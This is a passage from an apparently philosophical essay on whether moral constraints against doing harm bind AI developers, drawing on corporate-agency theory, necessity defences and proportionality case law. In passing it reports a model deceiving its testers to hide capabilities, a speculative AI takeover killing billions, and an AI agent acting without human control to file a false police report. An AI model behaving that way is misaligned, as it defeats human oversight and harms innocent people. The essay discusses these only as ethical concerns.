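Unruh gives a more promising answer in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023), arguing that doing harm needs no extra justification when it raises nobody's risk beforehand, an idea mentioned earlier in the discussion of consent. The drive to the supermarket raises no particular person's risk, so the extra weight in the fourth step disappears. In the invented example, each death that driving causes then counts the same as a death it prevents, and the total is zero whether or not the driver goes out.

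MacAskill and Mogensen had already answered a similar reply with a case from Frances Kamm. A town can buy an ambulance that will run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a greater number of patients on board. Each resident is as likely as any other to be the pedestrian or a patient, so the ambulance makes everyone safer on balance. They think most people would still say it would be wrong for the town to use it.

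Unruh's view seems at first to permit the ambulance, but a defender could apply the test again when the ambulance is about to hit a particular pedestrian, since at that moment it makes one person's death almost certain. No such moment arises in the long-term effects of a drive to the supermarket. Face search resembles the ambulance, because a false match sharply raises one man's risk of going to jail.

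This also answers the developer that says every option does harm. All of its options, including shutting down, will have countless unforeseeable effects, some of them terrible, but they differ in whose risk they foreseeably raise. Selling to careless police forces raises the risk to people who look like suspects, and building a dangerous model raises the risk to everyone.

MacAskill and Mogensen prefer another way out, which might seem to suit the developer better. If an act aims to improve the very long-term future, for example by making extinction less likely, the good it might do is on the same scale as its unforeseeable harms. They conclude that deontologists can escape paralysis by devoting their lives to the distant future, which would make morality extraordinarily demanding. A critic objects that this escape fails by the argument's own reasoning. If humanity survives longer, many more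 people will suffer harms traceable to whoever saved it, and if those harms count for more than the benefits, preventing extinction is among the worst things anyone could do. The objection seems right unless the benefits of a long future are much greater than its harms, and someone who believes that could use the same belief to defend ordinary acts such as driving to the supermarket.

### A company that both adds and removes risk

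A frontier developer may make everyone less safe by speeding up the race to build AI, while its research makes them safer. Suppose that its models raise the chance of extinction by three in a million, its research lowers it by four in a million, and it cannot do the research without the models. In a world of eight billion people, the developer causes 24,000 deaths in expectation and prevents 32,000.

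If we treat the 24,000 like ordinary killings, and killing one person is justified only by saving 1,000, the company would have to save 24 million people, far more than it does. On Unruh's view, however, the constraint against doing harm may have no special force here, provided we judge the models and the research together, because the same people bear the added risk and receive the protection, and each of them is slightly safer overall.

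Unruh's view is more plausible in this case, because no one could complain of being sacrificed for others. But it helps a company only if the company is right about both numbers, which nobody can measure, and right that the models and the research are inseparable. If it could do the same research on a rival's models, or on its own without releasing them, the added risk would be unnecessary. The offset would also apply only to the risk of extinction, so it would do nothing for the people in jail, who would have been better off without the product.

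### How much danger one company creates

One commenter on an online forum suspects that Anthropic is responsible, in expectation, for more than a million deaths among people now alive. Most of these would come from its AI killing billions of people while taking over, or from the theft of its methods or models, which might lead to other dangerous AI or huge wars. A million expected deaths equals a 1 in 8,000 chance of killing everyone. If AI as a whole has a 10% chance of killing everyone, Anthropic would have to account for only 1/800 of that risk for the expected deaths to reach a million. The estimate is a guess, but someone who shares Hubinger's fears could easily accept it.

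Another commenter replied that this was just the Paralysis Argument. The first commenter agreed, but thought the argument was a bit stronger than usual in this case. The second said it was weaker, because most Anthropic employees are only taking part in a process that might cause deaths, not causing them.

The first commenter conceded too much. A shopper has no idea how her drive might kill someone a century from now and no reason to expect it to cause more deaths than it prevents, whereas people at Anthropic can describe how an AI takeover might happen and are trying to prevent it. The point about employees is fair, but it does not protect the company itself. A better reply would be that the figure of a million includes only the deaths the company might cause and leaves out those its research might prevent.

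Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares AI companies to a taxi driver who wants to jump a canal bridge as it opens. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Unlike the driver, who asks for permission and knows the odds, an AI company has not asked most of the people it endangers, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability that its next model will cause a catastrophe.

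Häggström then considers a model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people. The expected death toll is 8,000, as many people as the face-search company hopes to save. He calls this "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on", but he does not treat the calculation as conclusive, because philosophers still disagree about how to handle tiny chances of enormous losses. His case does not depend on such small numbers, since he thinks the current risk is well into double-digit percentages. He argues that developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a model.

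The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development, because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying a limit like this to each release. If every new model had a 2% chance of killing everyone, humanity would have about a 49% chance of surviving 35 releases (0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49). Competing companies could therefore stay within the limit on every release and together still make extinction more likely than not.

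Developers test their models before release, but Häggström thinks these tests cannot meet the burden of proof. No test can cover every situation a model will face, and a model that can deceive its testers may hide what it can do. We could then rely on the tests only if we already knew the model was not deceiving us.

Häggström accepts that some companies race because they believe someone else will build the technology if they do not, but says that this explains their behaviour without excusing it. He concludes that it is morally impermissible to go on building ever more powerful AI without meaningful guarantees of safety. He calls on the companies to stop, and expects that it will take regulation and international agreements to make them. His case is strong against the race as a whole but weaker against a single careful company, because he does not work out whether total risk would rise or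 fall if that company alone withdrew.

### When constraints conflict

A company can get into a position where every option wrongs someone. Suppose that hospitals use its model to run ventilators, and the company discovers a flaw in the model that will soon let attackers kill thousands of people. The company can shut the model down remotely, but doing so would kill some patients before staff could switch them to other equipment. If it leaves the model running, it allows deaths that result from its own decision to release the model.

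It seems right for the developer to choose the lesser wrong, which here means shutting the model down after giving the hospitals as much warning as it safely can. But the lesser wrong is not always the one with fewer victims. In another of Hanna's cases, a woman set off a threat to five people last week. Five minutes ago she pressed a button that will save them by killing someone else. She can now press a second button that cancels the first, sparing the one person but letting the five die. Hanna thinks a deontologist would presumably tell the woman to press the second button, because she should never have begun to kill the one. Unruh answers that the five are no longer in danger, and that the woman might be wrong to endanger them again. Unruh adds that each argument would support the same conclusion even if the numbers were different.

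The face-search company would face a similar choice if its police contracts were already paying for defences against a dangerous model it had released. Ending the contracts would protect people from false arrest but cut off the money for the defences. Unlike the woman, who has only two buttons, the company has other options. It could sell other assets, ask a government to take over the defences, or end the most careless contracts first. It may not claim that its duties conflict until it has tried options like these.

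Even if the company chooses the lesser wrong, the people it harms are still entitled to demand an explanation, an apology and compensation, as Thomson's pie owner was. If the $40 million in compensation worked out earlier came out of the $100 million for research, and the benefit fell in proportion, the research would save 4,800 expected lives instead of 8,000. A simple consequentialist would probably refuse to pay. But Unruh's account suggests that the company should pay if the research protects people from rivals' models, because the research is then aid to people the company has not endangered, and the company's obligations to those it has wronged come first.

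If the research instead reduces a danger from the company's own models, the company has obligations both to the people its models endanger and to the people whom police jailed. It may have to deal with the danger first because the danger is more urgent and threatens more people. The jailed people would then have to wait for their money, but the company would still owe it to them, along with something for the delay.

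## Whether a company can be bound by a moral constraint

Suppose nobody at the face-search company knows that its product puts ten innocent people in jail a year. An engineer has measured how often the software's top candidate is the wrong person. A sales manager knows which police forces make arrests on a match alone, and a finance officer knows how many searches those forces buy. Anyone who put these three facts together could work out the number of innocent people jailed.

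If constraints apply only to individual people, it is hard to say who has broken one. None of the three knowingly contributed to a wrongful jailing, so ten people could go to jail every year without anyone violating their rights. The company would also be more like a bridge than a person. We judge a bridge by how many people it carries and how many it kills, not by whether it respects anyone's rights, and we rebuild it if another design would do better. Someone who judged the company that way would be satisfied with the 8,000 lives it saves in expectation.

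### Judgments that no member accepts

Philosophers who think companies can have duties often start by showing that a group can reach a judgment that all of its members reject. Say the company's three directors have agreed to sign a contract with a police force only if the software works well on that force's photographs, the force checks matches before making arrests, and the contract earns enough to matter for research. They vote as follows:

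| Director | Software works well? | Force checks matches? | Earns enough? | Sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Cleo | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors follow the majority's answer to each of the three questions, the company signs a contract that every director thinks it should refuse. If they vote on the contract itself, the company refuses a contract that it has just found to meet all its conditions. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. Futility Closet's *The Discursive Dilemma* (2016) retells his version, in which three employees vote on whether to give up some pay.

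Judges can face the same problem. In an example from *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, a defendant should get a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if somebody forced him to confess. One of the three judges finds only that the evidence was inadmissible, another finds only that the confession was forced, and the third finds neither. Two of the three favour a retrial, even though a majority rejects each ground.

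According to *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency*, the dilemma is central to Christian List and Pettit's 2011 case for treating groups as autonomous from their members. A company has to keep its judgments fairly consistent because customers, regulators and its own staff rely on them. This sometimes requires acting on a judgment that most of its members reject, and List and Pettit conclude that such a judgment belongs to the group.

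In *Responsibility Incorporated*, Pettit argues that we can hold an agent responsible if it faces significant choices, can recognise the relative value of its options, and can choose on that basis. A company whose board can read a report on false matches and cancel a contract because of it seems to meet all three conditions. Pettit adds that members may have excuses that the company lacks. Ada, Ben and Cleo each answered honestly and opposed the contract, but the company could have used a voting procedure that caught the problem.

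Critics reply that members can vote strategically. If Ada wants the company to refuse the contract but expects it to sign, she can say that the police force does not check matches, even though she thinks it does. Her vote gives that answer a majority, and the company refuses because of Ada's plan, not its own judgment. This is a good reason not to take a company's official views at face value, but the strategy works only if Ada answers several of the questions and can guess how the others will vote. Those conditions may not hold in a large company, where engineers might judge the software, a compliance team might judge the police, and neither group might ever see the contract.

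### Collins on organisations that do wrong

In *Organizations as Wrongdoers*, Stephanie Collins defines an organisation as a collective agent in which many people fill roles in a structure that has divided labour, rules, a chain of command and a collective decision-making procedure. Her examples include the Australian banking inquiry that reported in 2019, which found that the country's biggest banks had forged signatures, lied to customers and charged fees to dead people. The inquiry called the banks themselves culpable, but left open whether prosecutors should focus on them rather than on individual advisers.

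Collins thinks that when a company does wrong, the blame its individual members deserve can add up to less than the wrong. Because members divide the work, each knows little about what most of the others do. An employee may also have good reason to trust rules that turn out to be bad, and so many people may have helped make those rules that no one person is to blame for them.

She also argues that an organisation's act is distinct from the particular acts of its members. Australia could permit a coal mine by passing a law, through a court ruling or by applying an existing policy. Each route would involve different officials doing different things, but Australia would still have permitted the mine. An official who campaigns against the mine at weekends may still process the permit on Monday, and we cannot fully explain why without mentioning Australia's decision. Likewise, the face-search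 company could go on serving careless police forces after everyone who chose to serve them had left.

Collins holds that only something capable of moral self-awareness can be blameworthy. She thinks organisations have this capacity because their members are physical parts of them, so an organisation feels guilt when its members feel guilt in their roles. This second claim is harder to accept than the rest of her account. But a company might have duties even if it cannot feel guilty, because having a duty is different from deserving blame for breaking it.

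### The view that only people act

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility*, individualists think facts about individual people can in principle explain everything a group does. Some identify a company with its shareholders, and others with a set of contracts among shareholders, staff, suppliers and customers. To individualists, "the company sold face search to the police" is shorthand for what several people did.

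Individualists can still hold the directors responsible for the jailings. They can say that directors have a duty to find out what their product does, and that directors who never ask the engineer, the sales manager and the finance officer to share what they know have breached it. This covers most of what goes wrong in the face-search case, and it stops directors from using the company to avoid blame. It works less well if the directors took reasonable care and the information still got lost, or if those responsible have died, because then only the company is left to apologise and pay.

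*The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit* grants that companies can bear moral responsibility but denies that we should assign it to them. It argues that doing so achieves nothing that we could not achieve otherwise and conflicts with the basic values of a liberal society. Fines can cost shareholders money and lead to employees losing their jobs even if they did nothing wrong, so someone might reasonably worry about punishing companies. But a company could have a duty not to harm people even if nobody ever punished it.

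Whether a company is an agent matters more on some accounts of constraints than on others. If constraints come from each agent's special duty not to do wrong itself, a company can be subject to them only if it is an agent. On Quinn's and Kamm's accounts, constraints come from the standing of the victim, and a man the police wrongly jailed has the same standing whether a person or an institution helped to put him there. Someone must still be able to take his claim into account, but if Pettit is wrong and the company can't, its directors can.

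Woollard argued that a duty to prevent harm must be limited because it intrudes on the rescuer's own body and life. A company has no body, and only its owners and staff have lives of their own, so it may have to do more than a person would to prevent harm. That would not give it more freedom to cause harm. It might have to spend a larger share of its profits on safety research and still be forbidden to earn those profits by selling to careless police forces.

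### Whether large institutions should weigh totals

Some people accept that institutions are agents but think they should decide by adding up benefits and harms, even if individuals should not. The philosopher Robert Goodin made this case for governments in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995). In private life we usually know much about the people our choices affect, but officials mostly know averages. A minister who sets a speed limit can estimate how many people will die under each option, but not which people. Goodin thought utilitarianism suits such choices, even though it is a poor guide to private life. He also thought officials were less likely to do the terrible things that critics of utilitarianism imagine, such as killing a healthy patient for his organs, because they govern through general rules, which cannot easily single out one person.

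In their work on the death penalty, the legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argue that governments cannot rely on the distinction between acts and omissions. A private person who fails to prevent a murder has usually just not got involved, but a government always has some policy on murder, which it chose over others. If executions deter murders, a government that decides against executions has chosen a policy under which more people die, and Sunstein and Vermeule deny that it can excuse those deaths as mere omissions. They cited a study's estimate that each execution prevents about eighteen murders.

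Carol Steiker replied that even if governments have special duties, it does not follow that an execution is morally equivalent to a murder the state failed to deter. An execution is a deliberate killing and can also be an unjust punishment. She added that Sunstein and Vermeule's reasoning would justify other brutal punishments if they deterred enough crime. The figure of eighteen has not held up either. In 2012 the US National Research Council concluded that existing studies could not show whether the death penalty raises murder rates, lowers them or has no effect. A government that had executed people because of that figure would have killed them for an unproven benefit.

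Goodin is right that officials have to work with averages, but this does not permit them to ignore rights. Constitutions forbid torture and punishment without trial, and these limits apply especially to governments because governments can do so much damage. A minister may compare expected deaths when choosing a speed limit, but may not use such a comparison to justify framing an innocent man to frighten others.

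### Whether the argument carries over to companies

Goodin's point about averages fits a large AI developer quite well. The face-search company can estimate how many people police will wrongly jail, but not which people. A developer with hundreds of millions of users cannot consider them one by one.

Sunstein and Vermeule's point applies much less well to companies. A government is responsible for everyone in its territory and can regulate what they do, so in a sense it permits whatever it does not forbid. If the face-search company stops its research and a rival's AI later kills people, the company has not permitted those deaths, because it never had the authority to forbid them.

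A government may also impose some burdens that a company may not. It may take a farmer's field to build a flood barrier if it follows the law and pays him. A construction company that bulldozed the field to build the same barrier would wrong him, even if its estimate of the lives saved was correct, because nobody gave it the authority to decide that he should lose his field. The farmer can challenge the government's order in court and help to vote the government out, and the government can pay him by taxing everyone who benefits.

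A government that leaves an industry unregulated has not authorised it to trade away other people's rights, though a developer might argue that governments have left the job to companies. President Trump has so far encouraged AI companies to police themselves, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), and Congress has stopped short of regulating the technology. A company that wants to reason as governments do should also accept the duties that go with it. It would have to publish its policy, hear objections from the people likely to suffer, submit to independent review and pay compensation. Writing a public purpose into its charter, as Anthropic has done, is not enough, because the company's founders, not the public, choose that purpose.

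### What employees answer for

Even if the company itself does wrong, its employees may share in the wrong. In her book, Collins describes members who carry out a wrong, members who endorse it and members who fail to act against it when they should. The sales manager who signs up a police force that arrests people on matches alone helps to carry out the wrong. A colleague who defends the deal at a staff meeting endorses it, and an engineer who keeps quiet about the error rate may be guilty of an omission.

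Collins (2018), in *Who Does Wrong When an Organisation Does Wrong?*, took a stricter view. She assumed that every member is part of the entity that did the wrong, and argued that members have an excuse only if they use their role to signal that they disavow it. This seems too harsh on a new cleaner who has never heard of the false arrests, and too easy on a sales manager who writes a memo of protest and then signs the contract. An employee's obligations should depend on what she knows and can change. The engineer can refuse to release software that shows a misleading percentage, but the cleaner cannot. Before he started work at Anthropic, Carlsmith publicly criticised the position the company is in, but what he does in the job matters more.

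Employees can find it hard to see that there is anything to disavow. Lisa Herzog drew on interviews with 32 people in various organisations for *Reclaiming the System*. She treats organisations as a source of moral problems, including the loss of moral agency, as well as a place where they arise. An engineer whose job is to reduce an error rate may never hear about the people affected by the errors. A company could help by sending every report of a false arrest to its engineers as well as its lawyers.

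Collins would divide the cost of making amends according to each member's part in the wrong. Members who had no part in it could still owe something if they benefited from it or can repair the damage. If the face-search company owed a jailed man $200,000, the directors and the sales manager should pay more of it than the cleaner. In practice the company would probably pay from its own funds, so most of the loss would fall on shareholders, and the sales manager might keep his commission.

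### Whom experts and plaintiffs hold responsible

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries which AI risks are most severe and who is responsible for dealing with them. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. It covered 24 risks, from discrimination to dangerous capabilities. For each risk they knew about, the experts scored seven kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible).

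Developers of general-purpose AI received a median responsibility score of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, and governments, regulators and standards bodies received the same for most risks. The developers' high scores met the researchers' standard for consensus for most risks, which required more than 60% of answers to match the median and at least 90% to be within one point of it. Members of the public affected by AI mostly scored 2 or 3 for responsibility, but 4 or 5 for vulnerability. One expert thought governments bore even more responsibility than companies.

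These experts evidently find it natural to hold companies responsible, but their scores do not show that moral constraints apply to companies. The researchers defined responsibility as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence. A developer could therefore score 5 largely because it is best placed to fix the problem, and a consequentialist would assign the task on the same basis. The researchers also did not ask the experts to distinguish a company from its directors. The panel may be unrepresentative, since 79% of its members came from Europe or North America, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

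On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California statute against unfair business practices. The nonprofits accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance and say no industry has a right to regulate itself when its products are this dangerous, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They also say they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat, ABC News reports.

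The nonprofits are suing only organisations, although much of their evidence about what the companies know comes from individuals. They cite Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" and Elon Musk's warning of "civilization destruction". These are the opinions of two men, as an individualist could object, but a company can hardly claim to be unaware of a danger its chief executive describes in public. Anthropic has also acknowledged the danger in its own name by warning investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe.

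According to the complaint, an AI agent acting without human control sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. This incident is especially awkward for individualists, who think only people can break moral constraints. They have to trace the report to someone who was careless in building, releasing or using the agent, and there may be no such person. If police had arrested an innocent man because of the report, the company that built the agent would be an obvious one for him to ask for an apology and compensation.

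Other plaintiffs have also sued companies. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal reports that OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Unlike a bridge, the company changed its conduct in response to an objection, whether out of concern for the public or fear of the court.

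The nonprofits do not need a theory of corporate agency to win, because a judge can order a company to stop without deciding whether it is a moral agent. But the order has to apply to the companies, because if a judge ordered only Amodei to stop developing new models and he resigned, Anthropic could carry on under his successor.

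## How law tests similar claims: necessity and proportionality

Judges have often had to decide whether someone may break a rule, or interfere with a right, to prevent something worse. Their rulings show how courts have divided this choice into smaller questions and what evidence they demand. The rulings do not settle what is moral, because courts have sometimes enforced unjust laws and because juries must be able to apply legal rules.

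Necessity and proportionality are the areas of law closest to the face-search company's case. Necessity is a defence for someone who broke a rule to avoid a greater harm. Courts use proportionality to decide whether a government's aim justifies its interference with a right.

### The choice of evils

The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and professors, wrote a criminal code for American states to adapt. Section 3.02 of the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985) justifies conduct that would otherwise be a crime if it meets these conditions:

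- The person believes the conduct is necessary to avoid a harm to himself or someone else.
- That harm is greater than the one the law he broke aims to prevent.
- No other rule deals with the specific situation.
- The legislature has not plainly ruled the defence out.

The defence is also limited for people who helped to create the emergency. Suppose a camper recklessly starts a forest fire, then burns down a farmer's barn to stop the fire from reaching a village. He can use the defence against a charge of destroying the barn on purpose, but not against a charge of destroying it recklessly. The same limit applies to someone who was reckless in judging that his act was necessary. Someone who was negligent in either way likewise cannot use the defence against a charge based on negligence.

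The face-search company may not need a defence, because under the Code a supplier is normally an accomplice only if his purpose is to promote or facilitate the crime. The company expects false arrests but does not want them. To test the defence, suppose instead that a state makes it a crime to sell face search to police forces that arrest people on a match alone, and the company keeps selling to those forces to pay for its research.

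The first condition depends only on what the company believes. But the company has to believe that these particular sales are necessary, which is hard if it could raise the money in other ways.

The judge or jury, not the company, decides whether the harm avoided is greater, according to *Understanding Criminal Law* (Carolina Academic Press, 2022). A jury that multiplied probabilities by lives might accept the figure of 8,000. But the Code refers to conduct necessary to avoid a harm, and the company's research will almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives.

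Hawaii has enacted a version of section 3.02. The commentary in the Hawaii Legislature's *Choice of evils* addresses the objection that a disaster which seems to make a crime necessary may never happen, since a rescue ship might reach an overloaded lifeboat in time. Its reply is that self-defence involves the same uncertainty, because nobody can guarantee that an attacker will bring down his raised knife. The commentary supports a necessity defence where disaster is highly probable unless someone acts, and an AI catastrophe may not be that probable.

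A necessity defense would probably not cover acts meant to protect future generations. Hawaii's courts have held that neither a dolphin nor an unborn child is "another" whom a defendant may break the law to protect. People who might live in a thousand years would be even less likely to qualify than a child already in the womb.

The legislature's intentions may be the biggest obstacle to the company's defence. A state that banned sales to careless police forces would have known that vendors would lose money, and it could have made an exception for vendors that fund safety research. If it considered and rejected that exception, the company has no defence. Arguing that the ban was unwise would not help, since according to the Hawaiian commentary, disagreeing with a statute is no defence.

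The limit for people at fault matters most if the company also builds frontier models. The American Law Institute defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk in a way that grossly departs from how a law-abiding person would behave. A company that had recklessly released a dangerous model would be in the camper's position. So might a company that took its one-in-a-million estimate from its own staff and ignored outsiders who doubted it.

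### Imminence and lawful alternatives

Most American law is stricter than the Code. Hoffheimer's *Codifying Necessity* calls the Code's version of the defence "bad law almost everywhere". It finds that the federal government and most states have refused to enact any form of the defence, and that the states that did enact one restrict it heavily.

Hawaii added a requirement that the harm be imminent, and the Maine Legislature's *Maine Revised Statutes* require imminent physical harm. Delaware goes further, according to PocketLaw's *Justification — Choice of evils*, by requiring that the emergency arise "through no fault of the defendant" and that the need to avoid the injury clearly outweigh the harm the broken law exists to prevent. A developer whose own carelessness had helped create the danger from AI could not use this defence there, whatever the charge.

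A catastrophe that might happen in fifteen years is not imminent. The company could reasonably object that research has to start long before the danger arrives, because once a catastrophe is imminent it may be too late to do anything. But one purpose of requiring imminence is to limit the defence to cases where nobody has time to ask permission, and a company that plans to sell for twenty years has plenty of time.

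Many courts also deny the defence to anyone who had a lawful alternative. In Hawaii, a prisoner who escapes can use the defence only if he had been threatened with death, serious injury or sexual attack, had no useful way of complaining to the prison, and had no time to go to court. He must also have used no force against staff or other innocent people, and must report to the authorities as soon as he is safe. The company, by contrast, can go to a legislature or a court, and it can look for other ways to pay for its research.

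Political protesters have had similar problems. In *United States v. Schoon*, an American appeals court refused the necessity defence to protesters who had disrupted a tax office in Tucson because they opposed American aid to El Salvador. It did so partly because the disruption could not itself stop any killing in El Salvador. Congress would have had to change its policy, and the protesters could have lobbied Congress lawfully. The company's research has the same weakness, because it prevents a catastrophe only if the developers of dangerous models use it.

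### Killing some people to save others

The best-known English case on necessity concerns three sailors and a seventeen-year-old cabin boy, Richard Parker, who were adrift in the South Atlantic in 1884 after their yacht sank. On the twentieth day Tom Dudley, the captain, killed Parker with the agreement of the mate, Edwin Stephens, and the three men ate him. A ship rescued them four days later. The jury found that the men would probably have died if they had not eaten Parker, and that Parker, who was the weakest, would probably have died before them.

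The judges in *R v Dudley and Stephens* still found both men guilty of murder, though the Crown reduced their death sentences to six months in prison. Lord Coleridge asked, "Who is to be the judge of this sort of necessity?" He objected that the defence would leave the decision to the person who gained from the killing. He also asked why Parker had to die instead of one of the men.

Both objections apply to the face-search company. It profits from the sales it calls necessary, and the harm falls mostly on people its software misidentifies. The company has a better case than Dudley in that it does not intend for anyone to be jailed, and jail is less bad than death. But Dudley had much better evidence that the harm he did would save lives.

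The Hawaiian commentary, by contrast, says the defence could justify throwing some passengers off an overloaded boat to save a larger number, because every life has equal value. But in 1842 an American jury convicted a sailor, Alexander Holmes, of manslaughter for helping to throw passengers out of a lifeboat. The judge had told the jury that sailors owe a duty to their passengers, and that any sailors not needed to work the boat should be sacrificed first. By the same reasoning, a company that thinks safety requires someone to bear a loss should start with its own shareholders.

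In 2006, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court went further than the English judges. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany had passed a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked plane if this was the only way to stop the hijackers from using it to kill people. The court struck the law down, partly because the federal government had no power to pass it. It also held that killing innocent passengers to save people on the ground would treat the passengers as mere objects, and so violate their dignity and their right to life.

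The judges gave no weight to the fact that the passengers would probably die within the hour. They also doubted that officials would know what was happening on board, and they rejected the idea that people agree to be shot down by taking a flight. But they saw no violation of dignity in shooting down a plane that carried only the attackers.

An absolutist cannot rely on this ruling in every case. The court did not decide whether a pilot who shot the plane down anyway should go to prison. It also left open whether citizens have a duty to sacrifice themselves when an attack aims to destroy the state. Such an attack is the closest thing in the ruling to an AI catastrophe.

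The ruling also concerns deliberate killing. Law far more readily permits a policy that will cause deaths when no one chooses the victims. Stelzig's *Deontology, Governmental Action, and the Distributive Exemption* gives the example of a water tunnel under New York. Twenty-four workers had died digging it, and the city could expect about forty-two more deaths before it was finished. The city could keep digging, but if a cave-in trapped one worker, it would have to stop any work that endangered her, almost whatever the cost.

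Unlike people in a face database, the tunnel workers knew the risk and earned extra pay for it. Still, the example suggests a duty that the company could not avoid by pointing to its overall results. If it learns that police are holding a particular man because of a false match, it must tell them at once, even if admitting the mistake means losing a contract that pays for research.

### Paying for justified harm

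Someone who acts rightly in an emergency may still have to pay for the damage. In 1905 a steamship was unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, when a violent storm made it unsafe to leave. The crew kept the ship tied up, replacing the ropes as they wore out, and the waves threw it against the dock. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), Minnesota's highest court agreed that the captain had acted prudently but upheld a $500 award to the dock's owners, because the shipowner had deliberately saved its ship at their expense.

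Under the Model Penal Code, too, conduct can be justifiable in a criminal trial without affecting the victim's right to sue. A dissenting judge in *Vincent* argued that people who do business with shipowners accept the risk of storm damage, but that argument would not apply to Angela Lipps, who had no dealings with the face-search company Clearview. If a court applied *Vincent* to Clearview, the company would owe compensation to the people jailed even if its necessity defence succeeded.

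### The four steps of proportionality

A necessity defence concerns one defendant, after he has acted. Proportionality mostly concerns governments, and courts can use it to stop a policy that is still in force. European courts usually ask four questions:

1. Does the measure have a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime?
2. Is it suitable, meaning that it helps to achieve that aim?
3. Is it necessary, or would something less intrusive work as well?
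4. Does it strike a fair balance between the benefit and the harm to the people whose rights it affects?

Under the European Convention on Human Rights, the measure must also have a basis in law that is clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions.

Suppose a government ran the face-search business and spent the profits on AI safety. Preventing a catastrophe is a legitimate aim, and the research might help a little, which is often enough for the second step. But the government could pay for the research out of taxes and require other evidence before every arrest, so the policy would fail the third step and a court would not have to weigh 8,000 expected lives against two hundred jailings.

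Courts do not balance every right against other interests. The European Convention on Human Rights bans torture, inhuman treatment and slavery whatever the benefit. In 2002, police in Frankfurt threatened a kidnapper with severe pain to make him say where he had hidden an eleven-year-old boy, who was already dead. In *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights held that the threat was inhuman treatment and that the officers' wish to save the boy's life could not justify it.

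The right to liberty is less absolute, but the Convention allows a state to detain people only for reasons on a fixed list. One of these is reasonable suspicion of a crime, so police may arrest a man who turns out to be innocent. Raising money for research is not on the list. To defend a mistaken arrest, a government would have to show that the match and any other evidence gave its officers reasonable suspicion, and the value of the research would be irrelevant.

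The law has an exception that resembles a moral threshold. In an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, a state may suspend some rights, including liberty and privacy, as far as the situation strictly requires. It may never suspend the ban on torture. The European Court said in *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009) that a state need not wait for disaster before using this power. But the court found Britain's detention of foreign terrorism suspects disproportionate, because equally dangerous British suspects remained free. A government that believed an AI catastrophe was close might therefore be able to suspend some rights, subject to court review, but a company could not.

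### Rulings on police face recognition

South Wales Police twice used cameras to scan crowds that included Ed Bridges, once while he was shopping in Cardiff and once at a protest. The software compared each face with a list of people the police wanted to find. Bridges' lawsuit was the first anywhere to bring the technology before a court, according to SCL's *South Wales Police use of facial recognition technology was proportionate* (2020). He won his appeal on three of five grounds, according to Deka Chambers' *Judgment in Bridges* (2020). One of these was that the police had no adequate legal basis, because individual officers had too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where. Another was that the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

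In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal rejected Bridges's argument that the police's camera scanning was disproportionate. The judges thought the effect on him was negligible, and said that scanning many other people did not give that effect more weight. They described balancing as a matter of judgment, not mathematics.

Courts weigh the effect on the person who complains against the benefit to the public as a whole, which favours any programme that spreads its harm across many people. This helps developers who scrape public text, since each person usually loses very little.

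In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia on the issue that South Wales Police had won, whether the use of face recognition was proportionate. Nikolay Glukhin had held a peaceful one-man protest on the Moscow underground without notifying the authorities. Police found pictures of it on the messaging service Telegram, identified him within two days and later arrested him on the underground. The government did not deny using face recognition, and Russian law did not require police to record its use. The court strongly doubted that Russian law was clear enough. It assumed that the aim of preventing crime was legitimate, but said that live face recognition needs the highest level of justification. It found that using the technology to catch a man for a minor offence that endangered nobody did not meet a "pressing social need", and that Russia had therefore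 violated his right to privacy.

The judgment also quotes guidelines in which the European Data Protection Board says police must consider less intrusive alternatives, such as more officers or better street lighting. The Board adds that a police search of a database built by scraping faces from the internet on a mass scale would not be strictly necessary. If courts accept this, police in the EU could not lawfully search a database like Clearview's, however accurate its matches became.

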